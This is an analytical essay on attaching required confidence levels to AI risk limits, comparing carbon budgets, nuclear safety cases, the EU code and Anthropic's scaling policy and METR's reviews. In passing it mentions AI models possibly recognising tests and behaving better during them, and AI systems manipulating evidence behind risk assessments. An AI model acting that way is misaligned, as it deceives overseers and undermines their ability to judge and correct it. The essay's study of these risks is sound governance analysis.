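The EU has since gone further by asking for risk estimates. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its code of practice, gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk from a model, but these estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". One of the examples is "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". Developers must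 also sort each of the main risks into tiers defined by what a model can do, but adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional.

A developer may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. This margin is the closest thing in the code to a required confidence level. In setting it, the developer must allow for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that tests will miss some of what it can do, and that people will get around its safeguards. The developer must also consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which would be useful if developers kept a record of how their past estimates turned out. But the only rule for the margin's size is that it must "be appropriate for the systemic risk". The developer chooses the margin and explains the choice to the EU's AI Office.

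Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's approach to catastrophic risk. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current in December. The table compares that version's wording with the EU code's.

| Rule | When it applies | What the developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | At least before a developer puts a model on the market, whatever tier the model has reached | Risks are "acceptable", with an "appropriate" safety margin |
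| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | AI can "significantly help" people with basic technical training | A "strong argument" that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe |
| Anthropic, sabotage by AI | It is "plausible" that AI systems could make a later catastrophe substantially more likely | A "strong argument" that they will not |
| Anthropic, automated research | Anthropic will "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, probably because of automation | A "strong argument" on several points, including that AI is "unlikely" to cause catastrophe on its own |

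No entry contains a probability or a confidence level. Anthropic does at least require a stronger case to dismiss a danger than to raise it. Its sabotage threshold applies as soon as the danger is plausible, and only a strong argument can answer that danger. An assessor who is unsure should therefore treat the threshold as crossed and the danger as unresolved. This is cautious, but "plausible" could mean a 5 percent chance or a 30 percent chance, and a "strong" argument could mean one that gives 90 percent confidence or 99.9 percent.

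The last column is also less binding than it looks. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research centre GovAI. The February 2026 rewrite turned the requirement for a strong argument into a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own. The company argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

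Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has "strong evidence" that all such competitors can make the same kind of argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Because both promises require such evidence, doubt about competitors lets the company go ahead, whereas a required level of confidence would normally make doubt a reason to delay.

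Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, contained a numerical margin. It required a sixfold buffer between the company's current models and a capability threshold. Anthropic removed the buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about the right size. The company now makes informal estimates of how much further development will improve a model. It can update these estimates as new evidence arrives, unlike a fixed buffer, but they are harder for outsiders to check. A rough margin can still be useful when its right size is uncertain, because a safety margin exists to cover what assessors don't know.

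### "Very unlikely"

When AI developers do publish estimates of risk, they often give them in words. One part of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* examines whether the company's models might have dangerous aims that nobody has noticed, and concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". On the IPCC's scale, that phrase would cover any probability up to 10 percent. Anthropic may have a much smaller figure in mind, but a reader can't tell from the phrase. The difference matters because a 10 percent chance would be a thousand times the yearly risk of death that British nuclear regulators treat as the limit for a member of the public, which is 1 in 10,000.

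<br>

The report supports this conclusion with four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately flawed training and a review of the models' actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion is stronger than any of the four arguments for it, which is reasonable if they are at least partly independent. But Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test could mislead assessors in more than one of these lines of evidence.

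### What experts asked for

Experts agree more about who should check limits on AI than about whether the limits should be numbers. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

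| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk limit | 1.49 |
| There should be a single risk limit for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Participants were neutral more often on whether thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges than on any other statement, with 32 percent neither agreeing nor disagreeing. They generally agreed that thresholds should account for uncertainty, but that could mean stating a confidence level, adding a safety margin or only listing caveats. In a separate public consultation, one participant doubted that risk limits were practical because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

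Participants from outside the private sector tended to agree with Koessler and colleagues' proposal that companies derive capability thresholds from risk limits, with an average score of 0.70, while those from the private sector were almost neutral, at −0.08. The two groups also differed on whether a company that exceeds a capability threshold should notify an independent public body, with average scores of 1.33 and 0.50 respectively. Schuett and colleagues caution that the survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so its questions may have made them seem more desirable than participants thought they were.

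### Had AI progress doubled in speed?

In 2026 a dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research showed how much can depend on an unstated confidence level. The threshold is meant to mark when AI starts to speed up its own development dramatically. Anthropic treats it as crossed if AI could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before.

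The test for doubling combines several standards of proof. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, but it need only be "plausible" that automation is substantially responsible. Continued progress on the same trend must also seem "likely" to bring even more acceleration. "Expect" suggests a central forecast, with about even odds of being too high or too low, but the policy doesn't define the term.

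In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unredacted version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the unredacted version and calculated from one of its main indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

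The public statement was defensible as a report of a central estimate, but it was misleading about whether the threshold had been crossed, because it answered no when the case was close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Both organisations used the word "plausible" for this possibility. Under a rule that required high confidence that the models were below the threshold, that would have been enough to treat it as crossed.

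METR also made its own estimate, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI ability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

These numbers can be used to calculate how the required level of confidence would have changed a company's conclusion. If the uncertainty follows a skewed bell curve with a median of 1.9 and an upper end matching METR's interval, there is about a 40 percent chance that progress had at least doubled. A company that acts only when doubling is more likely than not would conclude that it had not reached the threshold, while one that must be 90 percent sure that progress has not doubled would conclude that it had. With the same relative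 uncertainty, the second company would have had to act once the central estimate passed about 1.55.

Like the percentages in carbon budgets, the 95 percent interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may not reflect messier work.

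METR's comparison also differs slightly from the one Anthropic's policy requires. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, while METR's baseline is the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. If AI was already helping then, that baseline is too high, and the acceleration under the policy's definition would be greater. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, which comfortably meets the policy's requirement that such an attribution be plausible.

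Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day before the filing, the company had written in the safety documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

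Anthropic used a forecast to act before the evidence from current models was conclusive, which is what an early warning should allow. On November 30 the company went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its policy allows it to consider a pause even when none of its formal commitments require one. But a forecast without a stated probability leaves the company much discretion, and another developer with the same evidence could have waited.

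### Who makes the estimates?

Anthropic's own staff assess the risks of its models, and its chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board normally learns of the decision afterwards. Its approval is necessary only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

The policy requires an outside review if a report covers models that cross the threshold for automated research and the company has removed information readers need to judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so its reading of an uncertain estimate also determines whether the review is compulsory. A stated confidence level would give the company less discretion.

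METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the way its questions were framed, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

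For the autumn assessment, METR had much better access. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

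That reason is hard to dismiss, since details of how a company sped up its research could help others achieve the same acceleration that the threshold is meant to catch. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader applying a stricter standard of proof would need to see that evidence to judge how wide the range should be.

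Independent review may become harder as AI does more of the work. Anthropic's August report includes a review of its risk assessment by the company's own model, Claude. In its policy, Anthropic acknowledges that once research is largely automated, AI systems might produce much of the analysis behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. Anthropic calls for "very high evidentiary standards" in that case, but again gives no number.

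## How could a required confidence be attached to an AI risk limit?

The percentage attached to a carbon budget is the chance that warming stays below a physical limit. A risk limit for AI is already a probability, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. A required confidence adds a second probability, which is how sure an assessor must be that a system's risk is below that limit.

A loaded die shows how a risk differs from confidence about that risk. The chance of rolling a six depends on the die, and nobody knows it exactly. Someone who has rolled the die 22 times without a six can be about 90 percent confident that the chance is below 1 in 10. More rolls can raise that confidence without changing the chance. Similarly, tests of an AI system mostly change how much assessors know about its risk, while safeguards can lower the risk itself.

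### Claims and confidence in safety engineering

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have long had to deal with both probabilities. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argued in *Confidence* that a claim about how often a system fails is incomplete without a stated confidence that the claim is true. A complete claim might be "fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, with 99 percent confidence".

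Testing can sometimes provide the required confidence directly. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) calculate that 4,602 test emergencies without a failure would justify 99% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. That holds only if the tests resemble real emergencies and the testers notice every failure. Experts have to judge how much any doubt about these assumptions lowers the confidence.

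Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor shows what can happen when a rule sets a limit without a required confidence. In the early 1990s, the software in the reactor's main protection system was supposed to fail in no more than 1 in 10,000 emergencies, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review then found that 1 in 1,000 would be safe enough for the plant as a whole, partly because the case for a simpler backup system was stronger. Regulators accepted the looser figure, and extensive tests later supported it with high confidence. But as Bishop and colleagues point out, nobody had clearly said how confident the regulator needed to be, or how far the evidence for the original figure fell short.

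British regulators expect risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". After Sizewell, members of an official study group suggested a companion principle, "as confident as reasonably practicable", but regulators had not adopted it by 2011. Bishop and colleagues found that safety standards in general gave little guidance on confidence. Current AI frameworks leave out a required level of confidence, which much older industries also struggled to specify.

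Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this work to AI safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They took a small part of one, an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks, and calculated how confidence in its seven components combined. Assuming the components are independent and must all be true, 95 percent confidence in the conclusion requires 99.3 percent confidence in each component. With 95 percent confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion is only about 70 percent. Several separate arguments for the same conclusion could give higher confidence, but Barrett and colleagues still expect high confidence to be very hard to reach when the components include judgements about the future.

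### A system close to the limit

An invented example shows how much the required confidence can matter. Suppose a rule allows a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000. Assessors put the median risk from a new system at 1 in 100,000, meaning they think the true risk is equally likely to be above or below that figure. They also see a 5 percent chance that it is more than 30 times the median. Their uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, which has a long tail on the high side.

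The average of this distribution is 0.85 in 10,000, and the chance that the risk is below the limit is about 87 percent. The table compares the system with the limit in five ways.

| What the rule compares with the limit | Risk per 10,000 per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median, or 50% confidence | 0.10 | Pass |
| 80% confidence | 0.57 | Pass |
| Average | 0.85 | Pass |
| 90% confidence | 1.4 | Fail |
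| 95% confidence | 3.0 | Fail |

The system, the evidence and the limit are the same in every row, so whether the developer may go ahead depends on the choice of test. The system would pass at all five probability levels in the IPCC's 2021 carbon budget table, which go up to 83 percent.

To pass at 95 percent confidence with the same relative uncertainty, the system would need a median risk of 1 in 300,000, a thirtieth of the limit. Carbon budgets need a much smaller margin for the same confidence because scientists know the TCRE far more precisely. Its 95th percentile is only about 1.7 times its central value.

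Better evidence could also change the result without changing the median. In the next table, the median stays at 1 in 100,000 and only the uncertainty varies.

| 95th percentile compared with the median | Chance that the risk is below the limit | Average risk per 10,000 per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times higher | 95% | 0.27 |
| 30 times higher | 87% | 0.85 |
| 100 times higher | 79% | 5.0 |

A rule based on the median would treat these three systems alike. Under a required confidence, a developer benefits from narrowing the uncertainty, as long as the new evidence does not also show a higher risk.

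### Why not average everything into one probability?

Someone making a single decision about a single system can object that a risk limit doesn't also need a required confidence. Suppose an assessor thinks a system's yearly risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 10,000. The assessor's overall probability of a catastrophe this year is then 1 in 10,000. If the decision is final and nothing more can be learned, it makes no difference whether that figure comes from a well-measured risk or from doubt about which of two values is right.

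Bishop and colleagues use the same averaging to calculate the chance that software will fail the next time it is needed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals also apply to an average, the mean of the estimated distribution, and so allow for uncertainty implicitly (NRC 1999). On this view the invented system should pass, since its average risk is below the limit.

The objection is sound for a decision-maker who has a complete distribution and believes it, but assessors seldom do. Bishop and colleagues note that experts find it hard to give even one or two points on such a distribution and are very poor at estimating its extremes. The average depends heavily on those extremes. In the invented example, about 40 percent of the average comes from the worst 1 percent of the distribution, so the pass depends largely on the part of the estimate that assessors know least about.

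If experts will commit to only one claim-and-confidence pair, it is still possible to calculate the worst average consistent with it. Suppose they have a doubt *x* that the risk is below *y*. In the worst case, the risk is exactly *y* if they are right, and failure is certain if they are wrong:

highest possible average risk = (1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

This bound on the average risk can never be lower than the experts' doubt. To be sure that the average is below 1 in 1,000, experts would need 99.91 percent confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. At the invented system's 87 percent confidence, they could be sure only that the average is below about 13 percent, which is useless as a safety claim. Bloomfield and colleagues think assessors could sometimes defend a milder assumption, such as that they are wrong by no more than a factor of 100. The invented system's average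 risk would then be at most about 14 in 10,000, still well above the limit.

Averaging also hides the value of further testing. In the example, the 13 percent chance that the risk exceeds the limit contributes 83 percent of the average. If a perfect test revealed the true risk, and the developer released the system only if it met the limit, the average risk of a released system would fall from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 60,000. A system with the same average risk, but well measured at 0.85 in 10,000, would gain nothing from the test, so only the first system justifies a delay for more testing.

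A regulator also has to decide whose average to use. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety system after a presentation, questions and discussion. Three doubted it and gave it a very high failure rate. The rest were about 90 percent confident that it would fail in fewer than 1 in 100 emergencies, yet their estimates averaged about 1 in 100, the limit itself. Requiring a confidence level doesn't settle such disagreements, but developers then know in advance how much doubt their evidence must remove.

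The average reflects how far the risk might exceed the limit, whereas a confidence test measures only how likely it is to do so. Suppose the assessors of the invented system realise there is a 5 percent chance that their whole analysis is mistaken, in which case the yearly risk is 1 in 100. Their confidence that the risk is below the limit falls only from 87 to 82 percent, so the system still passes a test that requires 80 percent. But the average risk rises almost sevenfold, to 5.8 in 10,000. It would be safer to require both an average risk below the limit and a stated confidence that the risk is below it, because each test can reject a system that the other would pass.

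### Practices that could carry over

Researchers who study AI risk limits do not appear to have compared them with carbon budgets. The lessons below are inferences from climate experience and AI safety work, and nobody has tested them together.

**Choosing the limit and the confidence together.** The invented system meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 with 87 percent confidence, 1 in 3,300 with 95 percent and 1 in 800 with 99 percent. All three figures describe the same system, just as one carbon budget can give an even chance of holding warming to 1.5°C and a 90 percent chance of holding it to 1.6°C. A legislature that sets the limit but lets developers choose the confidence leaves much of the decision to them.

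The Sizewell regulators could justify accepting a looser limit when the stricter one proved too hard to support, because a separate protection system could compensate. An AI regulator might have no backup whose reliability had been measured, in which case loosening the limit to gain confidence would simply allow more risk.

**Publishing several levels.** A developer could report its estimated risk at 50, 80, 90, 95 and 99 percent confidence, so readers could apply their own standard. The US Code of Federal Regulations already requires something similar for nuclear waste disposal. Applicants run a computer model many times with different values for its uncertain inputs, and each run gives a curve showing the chance of releases of various sizes. The application must display the full range of curves.

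For AI, the figures at 95 and 99 percent would come mostly from expert judgement, and printing them in a table could make them look as well founded as the other figures. A developer could reduce that danger by saying which figures come from measurements and showing how the others change when different experts are asked.

**Listing what the percentage omits.** The same nuclear waste rule requires 95 percent statistical confidence, but only in the claim that the mean of the modelled curves meets the limit. Extra computer runs raise this confidence by making the estimate of the mean more precise, even if nobody learns anything new about the site. With enough runs, the invented AI system would pass such a test despite a 13 percent chance that its true risk is above the limit. Readers would need a statement of what the 95 percent covers, like the label "TCRE uncertainty only" on the carbon budgets.

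The IPCC can roughly estimate the size of the omitted uncertainties in tonnes. AI assessors can name some of theirs, such as the chance that a model recognises tests and behaves better during them, but they often can't say how much these would change the estimate. A list of omitted uncertainties also can't include a danger nobody has thought of, and a long list may give the false impression that it is complete.

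**Fixing the method and the rule for updating it.** In a statement published by NRC (2000), a US nuclear commissioner warned that estimates of reactor accident risk "can be manipulated by subtle changes in assumptions". If developers must publish their method before they know the result, they have less room to adjust it until the system passes.

The method for estimating risk includes the choice of baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many organisations estimate only "marginal" risk, the extra risk compared with some baseline, and that AI developers choose different baselines. If each new model is compared with the most dangerous one already available, ten successive releases could each add a small amount of risk and pass, while the total kept rising. Climate scientists avoid this by measuring all warming relative to 1850–1900.

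Two proposals would make estimates of AI risk easier to trace. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes what would be needed to replace verbal thresholds with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that assign a probability to each step towards a harm and show how the steps affect one another. Barrett and colleagues suggest using language models to simulate a panel of experts, because others could repeat the exercise and get similar estimates. However, repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on the same material may make the same mistakes.

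An update rule should make a limit harder to loosen than to tighten. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends larger safety buffers when measurements are less accurate, and requiring more evidence to shrink the buffer when a system is more dangerous. The 2021 carbon budgets show why a buffer is useful, because revisions to inputs not covered by the stated percentage wiped out the extra safety of the 67 percent budget within five years.

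AI changes faster than the climate, so a fixed method will go out of date sooner. A new way to get more out of an existing model could make last year's tests irrelevant. The rule would need to let assessors add a newly discovered danger immediately but remove an old one only at a scheduled review.

Estimating a risk can be kept separate from deciding how much of it to accept. The IPCC leaves the choice of probability to governments. Caputo and colleagues likewise think that public deliberation and governments should settle how much AI risk is acceptable, even though companies have most of the technical knowledge. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

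Separation is harder for AI. Anyone can download a temperature record, but AI companies control access to much of the evidence about their models. The people estimating the risk also make choices that affect the answer, such as which attackers to consider and how long to look ahead. A regulator could set those choices in advance along with the limit, but it would need enough expertise to know which ones matter.

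### Differences between the climate and AI

Carbon budgets rest on a nearly proportional relationship between CO2 and warming, and on more than a century of temperature records, but AI has no comparable law. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The result depends on how much each month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. Gan takes the scenario's numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as "judgments, not estimates".

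A record of operation can't fill the gap quickly. By the same reasoning as for the die, it would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000. Running 1,000 copies of a model for 30 years would not be equivalent, because the copies share flaws and might all fail in the same circumstances.

Experience is more useful when assessors start with some confidence. Bishop and colleagues consider experts who are 99 percent confident that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 2,000 emergencies. Before any tests, the worst average failure rate consistent with that belief is about 1 in 95. After only 50 emergencies without a failure, that rate falls to about 1 in 1,750, because a system that fails often would probably have failed already. But 50 real opportunities for an AI catastrophe would be far too many to wait for. Simulated opportunities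 count only if the model behaves in them as it would in real ones.

Some AI risks resemble those that insurers and engineers already measure. Caputo and colleagues consider cyberattacks a promising place to start, because organisations already report incidents and smaller AI-enabled attacks are likely to come before larger ones. They are more doubtful about numbers for loss of human control over AI, where the possible outcomes vary enormously. A regulator could therefore require a numerical confidence for cyberattacks before doing so for other harms.

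Exceeding an AI risk limit would also be harder to detect. Scientists can observe warming pass 1.5°C, and a small excess usually does little extra damage. If an AI system's yearly risk of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 instead of the permitted 1 in 10,000, there would still be a 99 percent chance of no catastrophe in the first ten years. The developer could take those ten years as proof that the assessment was right. If a catastrophe then happened, it could be sudden and irreversible, leaving no option comparable to cutting emissions faster when warming is worse than expected.

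Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving a system a provisional safety rating and raising it after a period of successful operation. This makes sense where failures are survivable and assessors can learn from them. For a catastrophic AI risk, the trial period would expose people to the danger, so assessors would need most of the required confidence before release.

The total risk also depends on the number of developers. A carbon budget covers everyone's emissions, and a tonne of CO2 has the same effect on global temperature whoever emits it. A limit of 1 in 10,000 for each AI system, however, does not limit the total risk. If ten developers each ran one system exactly at the limit, the combined yearly risk would be nearly 1 in 1,000. Caputo and colleagues criticize company-by-company risk management on the same grounds, because society bears the combined risk from all the companies.

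Confidence levels for individual developers can't simply be combined into one for the whole industry. Suppose each of ten systems has an 87 percent chance of meeting the limit. If the assessors' errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten meet it is about 25 percent. If all the assessors depend on the same assumption, that chance could remain 87 percent, but a mistake in the assumption would put all ten over the limit. A regulator would have to know how the errors are related before it could state a confidence for the whole industry.

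### Is there an AI equivalent of a tonne of CO2?

Like a carbon budget, an AI budget would need a quantity that regulators can measure and control and that has a known relationship with harm.

Computing power is the most obvious candidate. Regulators can detect large data centres, and they can often predict a model's general abilities from the computing power and data used to train it. But Caputo and colleagues note that these predictions are less reliable for models specialised in areas such as biology, and for models that gain ability by using more computing power when they answer. Two models trained with the same amount of computing power can therefore pose very different risks.

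Using less computing power to develop more capable AI does not guarantee less risk, whereas every tonne of CO2 adds warming and scientists disagree only about how much. Gan examines a rule that reserves most of a company's computing power for customers and safety research, which slows the development of more capable AI systems. In ten versions of Gan's model with different assumptions about safety research, the rule reduced the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. But if safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance by 5.4 points, because the company spends more months operating each dangerous system before reaching the next.

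*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a broader measure called effective compute-at-risk, modelled on the way regulators weight a bank's assets by their riskiness. To include dangers that computing power alone would miss, it multiplies the computing power used in training by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the model acts and one for how many users and systems it can affect. But both factors compare a model with the most autonomous or most widely used one so far. If another company released a model twice as autonomous as the previous record, the scores of existing models would halve even though their behaviour had not changed. There is also no known way to convert the measure into a probability of harm.

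Another option is to budget the risk itself. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a system for continuously estimating AI risk, in which data, hardware and models each receive part of a total risk budget. A company could then see which component was using up most of the budget. However, the company would be comparing one estimate with another, whereas a government can count much of its CO2 from records of fuel burned.

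Gan shows why the period of such a budget matters. The AI Futures Project has suggested, as an example, that no company should create more than a 1 percent existential risk per month. A company that stayed at this ceiling for 30 months would create a total risk of 26 percent, and five such companies would together create a risk of 78 percent. Gan points out that a budget for the cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk month by month, would limit the total probability directly.

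Such a budget could have the same form as a carbon budget:

permitted years of operation for confidence *p* = total risk allowed ÷ the yearly risk that has probability *p* of being high enough

The yearly risk takes the place of the TCRE. Suppose a regulator allows the invented system a total risk of 1 in 1,000 over its lifetime. The table uses the same lognormal estimate as before.

| Required confidence | Permitted years of operation |
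|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 67% | 40 |
| 80% | 18 |
| 90% | 7 |
| 95% | 3 |

Raising the confidence from 50 to 67 percent cuts this budget by 60 percent, compared with 18 percent for the current 2°C carbon budget. The regulator could easily count the years of operation, but unlike tonnes of CO2, they would not be interchangeable. A year could become more dangerous when the developer updated the model, gave it new tools or sold it to new customers, so the assessors would need a new estimate after each change.

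Knowing more about how safety work affects risk would make such budgets more practical. In Gan's scenario, a regulator wants to guarantee both a ceiling on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. It can't do so if safety research might be only half as productive as the central assumption, but it can if it rules out productivity below 69 percent of that assumption. Gan does not say how sure the regulator must be to rule a value out, so even this guarantee would need a required confidence.
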